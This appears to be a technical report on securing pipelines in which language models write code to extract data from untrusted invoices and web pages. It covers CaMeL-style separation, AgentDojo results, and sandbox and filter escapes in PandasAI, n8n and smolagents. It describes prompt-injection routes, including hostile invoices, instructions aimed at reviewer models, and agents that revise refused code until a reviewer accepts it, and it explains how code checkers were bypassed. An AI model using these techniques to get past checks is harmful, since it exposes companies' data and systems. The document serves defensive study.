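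Calculations are another weak point. If the calculation is known in advance, the model can return the line items and a program written by the developers can add them up. This doesn't work when the rule for the calculation is defined in the document itself. In one report in *ExtractBench Pro*, a broadcaster's audience points count only up to a limit that depends on the number of advertising slots, so a programme with 26 points and ten slots contributes 20. A developer who has never seen the rule can't program it, and a model that applies it without running code may make a mistake. If such documents are rare, sending them to a person is simpler than running generated code.

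The remaining risk is a false value in a valid record, such as an attacker's bank account number. The company can reduce this risk by comparing the number with the one on file and asking a person to confirm any change. It can also drop free-text fields, which many invoice schemas don't need and which could leak another supplier's data.

### Selectors and small extraction languages

For documents that share a layout, a model can write a selector once and a fixed engine can apply it to every page. In *LiveWeb-IE* (2026), a model that reads both text and images produces a set of XPaths, expressions that locate elements in a web page. In *PACE* (2026), a model writes settings for each publisher's website, and the same extractor applies them without calling the model again.

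Having a model write instructions for a fixed engine keeps most of the savings of generated code. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) estimates that extracting five fields from each of 500 web profiles would cost $150 if a model read the page again for every field. With one model call to write the instructions, the estimate falls to between $0.002 and $0.10. Reading each page once for all five fields would cost about $30 at the same rate, so the realistic saving is smaller, but still more than 99%.

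Selectors fail when the layout changes, and may fail without an error message. *Landmarks and Regions* (Parthasarathy, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule that found flight departure times in emails by counting elements on the page. When an email also contained a hotel booking, the rule returned the check-in time as another departure.

Their own tool, LRSyn, looks for a label such as "Depart:", moves a set number of steps from it and takes the time it finds there. It also compares the layout around the label with the layout it learned, and tries another rule if they differ too much. The team built versions for web pages and for scanned invoices and receipts. LRSyn learned its rules from examples people had marked up, but a model could write rules in the same small language.

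Even a good extraction language can't infer a value that the page doesn't state, perform a calculation it doesn't support, or handle a layout for which nobody has written a rule. *Web Price Extraction* (2026), a review of methods for reading prices from websites, concludes that fixed rules work well only on sites with stable, predictable structures. The invoice company could use selectors for its largest suppliers and, for the rest, have a model return values that fit a schema.

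An attacker can still place a false total beside the label that the rule looks for. The remaining risk depends on whether the engine is actually restricted. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) describes a system that replaces some model calls with generated Python that uses only standard libraries, including the regular expression library. Python's standard library can open files, contact servers and start other programs. A safe extraction language has no such operations. The engine also needs a time limit to stop slow regular expressions.

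Scout's programs might fit into such a language too. They mostly look for sections, tables and keywords, and a fixed engine could offer those operations. Lin and colleagues used ordinary Python, so it is not known how much accuracy a restricted version would lose.

### Code written once, reviewed and frozen

Some extraction logic is too complicated for selectors but stays the same from one document to the next, such as joining a table that continues over several pages or matching credit notes with earlier charges. In that case, a model can write the program from a few samples, a person can review it, and the company can freeze it. Freezing means the worker runs only the version the reviewer approved, with the same library versions, and can't change the program.

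Generated code usually runs long before deployment, so a pre-deployment review isn't enough to make this safe. Evaporate runs its candidate functions on sample documents to decide which to keep, and the agents that Lin and colleagues used could run Python while developing their rules. A hostile sample could do damage before anybody has read the code. *SemPipes* (2026), which presents another system that writes data-processing code, warns that running such code requires a security-hardened sandbox. Development should also take place in a sandbox, without the worker's credentials.

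The more accurate methods are also harder to review. Evaporate's ensemble keeps up to ten functions per field, so an invoice with five fields could need 50 functions for one layout. A company that wants people to read the code may have to use one simpler function per field and accept lower accuracy.

Frozen code can't handle layouts that weren't in the sample. When Lin and colleagues had an agent write compact rules from a sample, the rules were on average 5.5 points less accurate on new documents than on the sampled ones. Scout reduced this gap to 1.7 points, partly by falling back on a broader set of rules when the compact ones found too little.

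When the program fails on an invoice, the pipeline should send the invoice to a person or to a model that returns schema-bound values. Any new program should go through the same review as the old one. Having the model rewrite the program automatically after each failure would undo the freeze and let an attacker trigger a rewrite by sending an invoice designed to fail.

The remaining risks are a hostile sample and an accidental flaw that the reviewer misses.

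### How many documents the code-writing model reads

Suppose a share *p* of documents is hostile, and each hostile document the model reads while writing the code has a chance *s* of changing that code. The chance that any one document the model reads changes the code is then *ps*. If the model reads *k* documents and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one changes the code is 1 − (1 − *ps*)ᵏ.

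For the invoice company, *p* is 0.1%, or ten invoices in 10,000. The table is based on an assumed *s* of 10%, though real success rates vary widely with the model and the attacker.

| Documents read while writing code (*k*) | Example | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One web scraper written from three pages | 0.03% |
| 10 | Evaporate's sample for one collection | 0.1% |
| 50 | A larger sample for one program | 0.5% |
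| 3,000 | Ten invoices for each of 300 supplier layouts | 26% |
| 10,000 | A new program for every invoice, for one day | 63% |

Very small samples can be enough when pages are uniform. *Co-Scraper* (2026) describes a system that writes a reusable web scraper from three example pages. But *k* must count every layout and every rewrite, so the company with 300 layouts faces a substantial risk even though it never writes code for an individual invoice.

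The formula also counts every successful attack equally, regardless of how much damage it does. When the worker writes a new program for each invoice, a successful attack may affect only one run, though one run can be enough to copy the whole archive. If an attack gets past the reviewer of a frozen program, it runs on every later invoice. A low probability of a successful attack therefore doesn't justify giving frozen code broad permissions.

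The independence assumption fails if an attacker can choose the samples. If a new supplier is hostile, all the invoices with its layout are hostile too. With ten samples and *s* still at 10%, the chance of at least one success is then 65% rather than 0.1%. If all ten contain the same trick, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance could be as low as 10%.

The way a system picks its samples can also help an attacker. Scout starts with the document least typical of the collection, then repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen. This covers different layouts well, but an attacker could get a hostile document selected by making it unusual. Evaporate searches for passages that mention the field being extracted, so an attacker could repeat the field's name. Random sampling is harder to manipulate, but it doesn't help when one sender supplies every example of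 a layout. For new suppliers, the company should use samples it has made itself or start with schema-bound values.

### Choosing a design

A company should choose the first row that fits its documents, and can use different rows for different groups of documents.

| What the documents require | Design | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short documents that state the values or let a reader infer them | The model returns values that fit a schema | A false or planted value in a valid record |
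| Long lists or known calculations | The model returns schema-bound values in parts, and developer-written code joins or calculates them | Missing rows, or context lost between parts |
| Many long documents in a few stable layouts, where reading everything costs too much | The model writes selectors for a fixed engine | Silent errors after a layout change, or unsafe features in the engine |
| Stable documents with logic that selectors can't express | The model writes a program from a few controlled samples in a sandbox, then a person reviews and freezes it | A hostile sample or a flaw that the reviewer misses |
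| A few documents that each need their own calculation or measurement | A person extracts the values | Human error and delay |
| Many such documents, where tests show that code improves accuracy enough to justify the cost | An agent writes and runs code for each document, in a sandbox that holds only that document | Any document can steer the code, so safety depends on what the code can reach |

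## Keeping document text away from the model that writes the code

If the model that writes a program never receives any text from an invoice, the sender can't use that text to change the program. The company then doesn't have to rely on the model's resistance to prompt injection. Researchers have built several systems on this principle, and very few of the attacks they tried succeeded. The principle is hard to apply to extraction, though, because a model usually has to see an invoice before it can write a program that finds the total.

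### Six patterns for separating text from actions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build agents that handle untrusted text. In all six, once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, so every pattern limits what the agent can do.

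Half of the patterns are poorly suited to extraction. In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never receives their results, so it can't read an invoice. Context minimisation removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its answer, which mainly protects against malicious users. Plan-then-execute fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads anything, but a malicious document can still change what those calls contain.

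Map-reduce is a more natural fit. A separate model call handles each document (the "map" step), and a later step combines the results ("reduce"). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices in a set of files and emails them to the accounting department. If one agent reads everything, a hostile file can contain instructions to open other files and send their contents to an attacker. With map-reduce, each model call sees one file and returns only yes or no. The worst outcome is that a hostile file is counted as an invoice, which its sender could have achieved by sending a real invoice.

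The combining step needs protection too. It can be a model if the format of the results is too narrow to hold an instruction, or it can be ordinary code if no single false result can change the output much. Adding up the results doesn't meet that condition. If 10,000 invoices average $500, a single false invoice for $5 million roughly doubles the day's total, though it hardly changes the median. Map-reduce also rules out putting several invoices into one model call, because a hostile invoice could alter the records of the others.

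Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a more general design that splits an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions, plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can use without seeing their contents. For example, the privileged model can give the instruction "store $TOTAL in the total column", and ordinary software fills in the value when it carries out the instruction. If the quarantined model returns a hostile sentence instead of a number, the sentence stays in the variable, where no model with tools will read it.

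In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a whole program in advance, including any loops, conditions and calls to the quarantined model. The program then runs on the untrusted data. The code is still AI-written, but the model wrote it from a trusted request alone.

### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It closes a gap in the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025) gives an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right actions, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead.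 The assistant then carries out the plan unchanged and sends the document to the attacker.

In CaMeL, the privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and uses them to write a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program one statement at a time. Whenever the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model along with a schema for the answer, such as "an email address".

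The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). When the program computes one value from another, the new value keeps the tags, so an address that the quarantined model found in the notes stays marked as coming from the notes.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a short Python function written in advance. The policy receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. In Bob's case, it might allow the assistant to send documents to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other address.

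CaMeL doesn't use a model to decide whether text looks malicious. Willison considers this a major advantage, because attackers will look for whatever a filter misses. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and overly strict ones produce so many approval requests that users stop reading them. The DeepMind team says CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection.

### Results on AgentDojo

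The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and an online bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. The attack text is in the data the agent's tools return, such as an email or a web page.

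AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated accounts, because an injected instruction might also fool a model acting as judge. The tasks involve office work and payments, so the scores don't measure how well a system writes extraction programs.

The DeepMind team wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests support this for security but not for usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack and 195 of 629 when it was. *Kairos* (2026) found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of its tasks when not under attack, while an undefended agent completed 83%. Both papers present rival systems, and the *SecureClaw* researchers had to adapt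 CaMeL's published code to run it, so the results may understate what CaMeL can do.

Some of the loss comes from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policy checks halves CaMeL's task completion in the banking environment. The rest comes from planning without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers on this study also worked on CaMeL. CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

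The security score has limits too. Even if the cases were independent, zero successes in 629 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 0.5%. The attacks may also be too weak to test newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 cases on an extended version of AgentDojo, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. They warn that this doesn't show immunity, because stronger attacks have worked on every leading model in large competitions. CaMeL's structure is a better argument for using it, because the privileged model can't follow instructions in text it never sees.

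### Attacks on the separation

That argument holds only if untrusted text never reaches the privileged model, but such text can reach it when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One queried a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator gave instructions to both. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, while a hostile database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

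The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary, including the hostile text, into its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as trusted, so its privileged model read the hostile text and added an email to its program.

The team's remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the 949 cases, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. An invoice company could create the same weakness by having one agent read invoices and send a second agent a sentence describing the problem cases.

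A hostile document can also influence which part of a program runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement without departing from its plan. An invoice program that skips the bank-account check for credit notes would have a similar weakness, because an attacker could label an invoice as a credit note.

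Garby and colleagues found two leaks in the way CaMeL tracks values. The first comes from branches. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if a secret account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and still counts as public, even though its value now reveals something about the balance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, likewise finds that tags that follow data but ignore which branch the program took are not enough for every plan. The second leak comes from retries. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and CaMeL's retry loop lets an attacker collect the bits one by one.

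A short invoice program is unlikely to contain such a construction by accident, so these leaks probably matter more in systems that run many different programs. Garby and colleagues built an agent with mathematically proven tracking. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring an approval before any payment.

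### The invoice worker, rebuilt

In a CaMeL-style version of the invoice worker, the privileged model receives a request to extract five fields from each of today's invoices, store the records, and send an invoice to a person if its bank account differs from the one on file. It also sees the schema and descriptions of five functions, but no invoice. It might write this program:

```python
for pdf in todays_invoices():
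    record = read_invoice(pdf, schema=Invoice)  # quarantined model
    if record.account == account_on_file(record.supplier):
        store(record)
    else:
        ask_a_person(record)
```

The interpreter lets the program call only these five functions. A policy on `store` repeats the account check, in case the privileged model leaves it out.

| What the hostile invoice contains | What happens |
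|---|---|
| A hidden request for code that copies the other invoices | It fails, because the model wrote the program before the worker opened the invoice |
| A hidden request to look up other suppliers' details | It fails, because the quarantined model has no tools and sees one invoice at a time |
| A supplier name with a quotation mark, followed by code | It fails, because the interpreter handles the name as a value, though the database functions must still use parameterised queries |
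| The attacker's bank account under a known supplier's name | The invoice goes to a person, who may still approve it |
| A false total, date or invoice number | The false value enters the database |
| A malformed file that exploits a flaw in the PDF parser | The attack can succeed, so the parser should run in a sandbox |

The program can stay the same as long as the request does, and a developer could have written these six lines by hand. CaMeL is more useful when requests vary, for example when analysts ask new questions about the archive every day. It doesn't reduce the cost of reading the invoices, because a model still reads every one. A company that wants generated code to save money needs a program that finds the values itself.

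### Why extraction code is hard to write unseen

Peters-Gill and colleagues had to give the privileged model a full description of the data each tool returns, because the model writes code for that data before seeing it. A developer can write these descriptions once for a company's own tools, but an invoice from a new supplier comes without one. Even with the descriptions, most failures occurred because the privileged model had committed to a plan before seeing the data.

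A model can try to cover every possibility in advance, but the programs become long. Foerster and colleagues found that plans for operating a computer averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. About half the steps in a plan were fallbacks that didn't run. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen as they worked. Invoices vary less than computer screens, but a program for hundreds of unseen layouts would have the same problem.

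The company can instead give the model some knowledge of the layout without giving it text that an attacker wrote.

#### Trusted samples

The safest sample is one in which the company controls every word. An employee can copy a supplier's layout into a blank document and fill it with invented values. If each layout takes 15 minutes, 300 layouts take 75 hours. The work may be worthwhile for regular suppliers, but not for one that sends a single invoice. A real invoice from a long-standing supplier isn't a safe substitute, because somebody may have broken into the supplier's mailbox.

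Invented samples probably reduce accuracy, because they lack the oddities of real invoices, such as a second tax rate or a description that spans two lines. The company can measure the loss by running the program on real invoices in a sandbox and having a person check the results, provided nobody shows those results to the model.

#### Page structure without the text

Software can also replace every word on the page with a placeholder, such as "word", "date" or "amount", in the same position. *PlanTwin* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that work with local files, giving the planning model a stand-in with a fixed schema instead of the files themselves.

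Masking the words on an invoice also removes the labels, so the model may see six amounts in the right-hand column and be unable to tell which is the total. To avoid this, the software can keep words from a fixed list, such as "total", "VAT" and "due", and mask everything else. An attacker would struggle to write a useful instruction with those words alone. Ordinary code should do the masking, because a model could follow instructions in the text it was supposed to mask.

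Selectors for web pages often rely on the names that a page's author has given to its elements, and an attacker can choose those names. The software has to replace them with neutral codes and translate the codes back when the selector runs. Field names in PDF forms carry the same risk.

#### Typed summaries

A quarantined model can read the invoice and fill in a form about its layout. The form might have fields for the number of columns in the table, the order of the day and month in dates, and whether the total is beside or below its label. The model that writes the code receives only the completed form. *SPA* (2026) describes a planning system in which every answer from the quarantined model must fit a JSON schema.

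A schema that allows free text isn't enough, because a text field can contain an instruction and still be valid. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a strict description of the functions it covers, such as one that limits function names to 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this, but they don't rule it out.

The safest form has no text fields. A form with ten yes-or-no questions and two questions with eight possible answers each can be completed in 2¹⁰ × 8² = 65,536 ways. A hostile invoice can influence which completed form the code-writing model receives, but the developer wrote every word in all of them. The worst outcome is probably a program written for the wrong layout. Garby and colleagues report that FIDES, another system that separates planning from untrusted text, uses similar reasoning in an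 optional rule that lets values through if they come from a small fixed set. They caution that nobody can tell from a single run whether such a value is legitimate.

If the program needs a label that isn't on the form, a variable can hold the label. The model can write "find $LABEL and take the amount to its right" without receiving the label's text. The program must search for exactly that text and never treat it as a regular expression or code.

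#### Which method to use

Error messages can defeat all three methods. When Python can't convert a piece of text to a number, its error message quotes the text. If the pipeline returns errors to the model for repair, an attacker can get a sentence to the model by putting it where an amount should be. The pipeline should return only the type of error and the line number. It should also keep file names and email subject lines away from the model.

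For suppliers that send many invoices, trusted samples are probably the best choice, because people can see everything that went into the program. For other suppliers, a typed summary can select one of the programs the company has already reviewed, so a new layout never causes the worker to write new code. If no program fits, a model can return values that conform to a schema.

None of these methods works when the document defines its own calculation, as the broadcaster's report does with its rule for counting audience points. A model has to read the rule to write code for it, and an attacker can put an instruction in the same place. If the company runs code for such documents, it has to rely on limiting what that code can access.

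### Documents that falsify their own values

The patterns restrict which actions run, but a hostile document can still falsify the values in its own record. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls a closely related problem "judgment manipulation". An agent has to read data to make a decision, so the data can distort the decision even if the agent never mistakes it for a command. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit in their design for screening job applications, where applicants can trick the model into overstating their own years of experience but can't lower another applicant's score.

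The simplest way for a sender to falsify an invoice is to print a false total, which would fool a clerk as well. The sender can also hide a different total in white type, so that the record doesn't match the page a clerk sees, or instruct the quarantined model to return a number that appears nowhere on the invoice. A program that only copies values from the page isn't vulnerable to such an instruction, but it may still copy the hidden total.

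CaMeL's tags don't solve this problem. A tag can correctly identify the invoice a total came from even if the total is false. A policy can use the tag to block an automatic payment, but it can't determine the right amount.

Checks that use only the invoice are useful but limited. Adding up the line items catches many extraction errors, but an attacker can make the false numbers add up. Comparing the PDF's text with an image of the page can reveal hidden text. Foerster and colleagues examined similar checks for agents that operate computers, including comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model confirm the first one's answer. They designed attacks against both, using fake notices in the page's code and small changes to the pixels of an advertisement.

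A stronger check uses information that the sender doesn't control, such as the purchase order or the delivery record. If the company ordered goods for $480 and the extracted total is $4,800, the worker should hold the invoice for a person to review, even if the record fits the schema and every action ran as planned.

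## Checking generated code before it runs

If a model has to read a document before it can write code to extract the data, the company can still inspect each program before the worker runs it. The quickest check is a keyword search, which takes a fraction of a second, and the slowest is having a person read the code and approve every run. These checks catch careless mistakes and produce useful alerts. They don't reliably stop a determined attacker, and developers who relied on them for that have had to patch them repeatedly.

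### Banned words

The simplest filter searches the program's text for words such as `exec` or `subprocess` and rejects the program if it finds one. A developer can write it in an afternoon, and it will catch system commands that a model includes by default.

A crude filter that searches code for forbidden words will reject a harmless program that mentions a column named "evaluation", because the word contains "eval". It will also miss harmful operations whose names aren't on its list. For example, pandas, the usual Python library for tables, can write files, fetch a table from a web address and load pickle files, all through functions with ordinary names. A program can also assemble a forbidden word from pieces while it runs, so the whole word doesn't appear in the code being checked.

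A search like this works better on the company's own code, because its developers aren't trying to evade it. *An investigation into code injection vulnerabilities caused by generative AI* (Hair, 2024) describes how the security company Snyk's engine scanned more than 4,000 public Python repositories that used common model services. One common mistake was using `eval` to read a model's JSON answer. The pipeline then runs any code the model returns, even if its developers think it only accepts values. Python's `json.loads` reads the same answer without running it.

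### Syntax-tree allowlists

A syntax tree represents the grammatical structure of a program. For `total = price * quantity`, it contains an assignment, a multiplication and three names. A checker can build the tree without running the program. Because the tree records the grammatical role of each part, the checker can distinguish a column named "evaluation" from a call to `eval`. It then compares every part with a list of what is forbidden (a denylist) or permitted (an allowlist). An allowlist is safer because it blocks everything not on it, including dangerous functions that nobody thought of.

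The agent framework Langroid applies this method to short pandas expressions, which need far fewer operations than whole programs, so the list can be short. According to Langroid's *Code Injection Protection with full_eval Flag*, the check is on by default, and developers can switch it off in environments they trust.

The main weakness of checking a syntax tree is that it shows only names, while the harm depends on what those names refer to when the program runs. In Python, code can often use a permitted object to reach others connected to it, including libraries that are not on the allowlist. An allowlist should therefore name individual functions, because allowing all of pandas permits far more than reading a table.

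### PandasAI, 2023 to 2026

PandasAI, the library that turns questions about a table into Python, had filters that attackers could bypass in this way. NVIDIA dates the first public report, by an outside researcher, to 29 April 2023. That August, two flaws that let a remote attacker run code received CVE numbers, which identify publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023) covers crafted requests to the library's prompt function, and GitLab's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023) covers a function named `_is_jailbreak`, apparently one of the library's own defences.

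A later flaw is closer to the invoice company's problem. OSV's *CVE-2024-23752*, an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, describes an attack in which someone creates a table containing a plain-English description of the code they want, and PandasAI generates and runs it. PandasAI's developers had already tried to restrict code execution after the first of the 2023 flaws.

By 2024, PandasAI blocked certain imports, used allowlists and tried to detect prompts meant to get around its rules. NVIDIA's red team bypassed all three defenses, according to CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025). In Python, modules that a library has imported usually remain reachable through that library, so generated code could call forbidden modules through the permitted libraries without importing them. The team also used encoded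 text to hide what the code would do.

NVIDIA reported its findings on 27 June 2024, and the maintainers released fixes for the attack it had demonstrated on 16 July. On 22 October, NVIDIA brought in the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and developers handle vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed on 20 November that they had dealt with the original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them an updated version that still got past their defences. CVE-2024-12366 was published on 11 February 2025, more than 21 months after the first public report.

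The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" at the time, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025). But it would have been hard for a company to find out whether it was safe to upgrade, because the advisories conflicted. The CERT Coordination Center lists versions 2.4.3 and earlier as vulnerable and recommends new security settings as the remedy. GitLab's *CVE-2024-12366* lists only versions up to 2.4.2 and gives no available solution.

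The maintainers also added a sandbox. PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment* strongly recommends it for untrusted input and production use. YLChen-007 reports in *Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor* that version 3 removed the old syntax-tree checks as part of a move to the sandbox, but left the sandbox off by default. Developers who upgraded without turning it on would have had less protection than before.

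INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the problem in versions up to 3.0.0 and reports that the vendor didn't respond to the disclosure. The researcher demonstrated the flaw on a test server that reproduced the relevant code, but this test doesn't show how easily an attacker could get a model to write the harmful program. YLChen-007 rates the flaw as critical, but INCIBE's record rates it as medium on the newest severity scale.

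### Careful checks that still failed

Filters more elaborate than PandasAI's have also failed. *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (Nehorai, 2026) describes bypasses of two code checkers in n8n, a platform for automating business processes. The company had already strengthened both checkers after earlier reports.

By default, the Python checker forbade every import and 22 built-in functions, and it examined each part of the syntax tree. Nehorai used Python's text formatting to inspect internal objects, then got usable references to them from error objects. Python began attaching those references to certain errors in version 3.10. Upgrading the language can therefore make an unchanged checker's rules inadequate. The JavaScript checker overlooked `with`, a rarely used statement that changes what a name refers to.

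n8n released patches, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) lists another Python escape from February, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) lists one from June. All of these attacks required a logged-in user. That requirement wouldn't protect an extraction pipeline in which the model writes the code, because anyone who can send an invoice may be able to influence it.

The damage an attacker could do with the Python bypass depended on where the code ran. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), the attacker could take over the whole n8n installation in internal mode, but only a separate container in external mode.

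### Why no checker can be right about every program

No checker can correctly predict for every program whether it will delete the invoice archive. An attacker could write a program that runs the checker on its own source code, deletes the archive if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful". The checker would be wrong either way. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to prove that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, and Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs compute.

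The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but a checker can still be right about most invoice scripts. For the rest, it has to let some harmful programs through, refuse some harmless ones, or give no answer.

A strict allowlist refuses some harmless programs because it checks only whether every part of a program is on the list, not what the program will do. If the list contains only arithmetic, simple text functions and loops of limited length, no accepted program should be able to open a file or contact a server. But the checker will refuse a program that needs an image library to straighten a scan. Each addition to the list allows more useful programs and may give an attacker another way through. A company that can manage with a very short list would do better to use a small extraction language with a fixed engine than to forbid most of Python.

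Even a perfect analysis of what the code does wouldn't always show whether it is safe to run, because the same line can store the right bank account for one invoice and an attacker's account for the next.

### Restricted interpreters

A restricted interpreter controls the program while it runs, using the same language and usually the same process as the application. The local interpreter in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for agents that write code, is one example. It goes through the program's syntax tree. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, it executes the program operation by operation, permits only the imports the developer lists, performs only predefined operations, and limits the number of operations.

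This catches problems that a check beforehand can miss, such as a loop that runs forever only on one unusual invoice. Hugging Face acknowledged early on that the method was "not watertight". For example, a program with permission to use an image library could save thousands of pictures and fill the disk.

More serious failures followed. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) describes an escape from version 1.14.0 that used permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host, despite checks before and during execution. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) describes a second escape, through special Python attributes that the interpreter didn't fully check. That attack works by prompt injection, the method an invoice sender would use. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* now states that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and tells developers to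 run untrusted code elsewhere.

The restrictions also help only if the application uses them. Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, offered a component that answers questions about CSV files. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27966* reports that the component permanently enabled a LangChain setting called `allow_dangerous_code`, which gave the model an ordinary Python interpreter. OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4* (2026) adds that users could not switch it off. Version 1.8.0 fixed the problem. Before approving a tool, a reviewer should check which interpreter it starts by default.

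### Review by a second model

A second model is a useful check for careless code because it can compare a program with the task it is supposed to perform. The comparison may reveal that an invoice script opens every file in a folder or takes the total from the wrong column, even if every function it calls is on the allowlist.

The reviewing model can also be fooled. A hostile invoice may cause the model that writes the code to state, in a comment to the reviewer, that an administrator has approved the program. Removing comments before the review is easy, because Python's syntax tree doesn't contain them. Text values are harder to remove, because they may contain an instruction to the reviewer or the web address that reveals the attack. If the same model writes and reviews the code, the same wording may fool it twice.

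PandasAI added a model-based check after NVIDIA's reports. PandasAI's *Advanced Security Agent* describes it as a beta feature meant to identify questions that could produce malicious code. NVIDIA warns that attackers can still bypass such checks. In an extraction pipeline, the check also needs to examine the generated code, because the developer's request may be harmless while the invoice contains the attack.

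Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when almost all programs are harmless. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of harmful programs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the invoice company generates 10,000 programs a day and one harmful program appears every ten days, the reviewer will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each harmful program.

Retries also make missed attacks more likely. If a code-writing agent can revise a refused program and resubmit it, a reviewer that misses 10% of harmful versions will accept at least one of five harmful versions about 41% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. An agent that sees the reasons for each refusal may get harmful code accepted more often, even if it is only revising the code to finish its task. The pipeline should therefore limit retries and send repeated failures to a person.

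Simpler checks don't have the same weakness. According to its documentation, KodeAgent, another project that runs model-written code, applies an import allowlist and a syntax-tree check before the model's review, and nobody can "socially engineer" the syntax-tree check. That is a good reason to run it before the review, though a program can still evade it in the ways that defeated n8n's check.

### Approval of each run

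With this safeguard, the worker waits before every run for a person to approve the program. Someone who knows the business can catch an error that no general-purpose checker would recognise, such as a payment to a supplier that closed last year. Approval is also a sensible precaution before an action the company can't undo.

Human review fails as a check on every program because harmful programs are so rare. If one appears every ten days, a reviewer who approved all 100,000 programs from that period would be wrong only once, and might not learn of the mistake for months. This makes NVIDIA's warning about people approving code without reading it plausible.

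The company could test whether reviewers are still reading the programs by occasionally inserting one with an obvious fault, such as code that opens another supplier's invoices, and recording how often they notice. It should make sure that the planted program can't run even if a reviewer approves it. Very short approval times are another warning sign. A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped reading, because nearly every program deserves approval.

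Reviewers will do better with fewer, clearer requests. "This program will open 340 files" is easier to judge than 80 lines of Python. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should write this description, because hostile text can influence what the agent writes. But the software can list only the actions it recognises, so its description may omit any that are hidden in the code.

### Which checks to use

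A syntax-tree check adds almost no overhead per program, and generated code contains enough accidental flaws to make even a modest filter worthwhile. NVIDIA, which broke PandasAI's filters, still recommends filtering as an additional layer of defense because it reduces opportunistic attacks.

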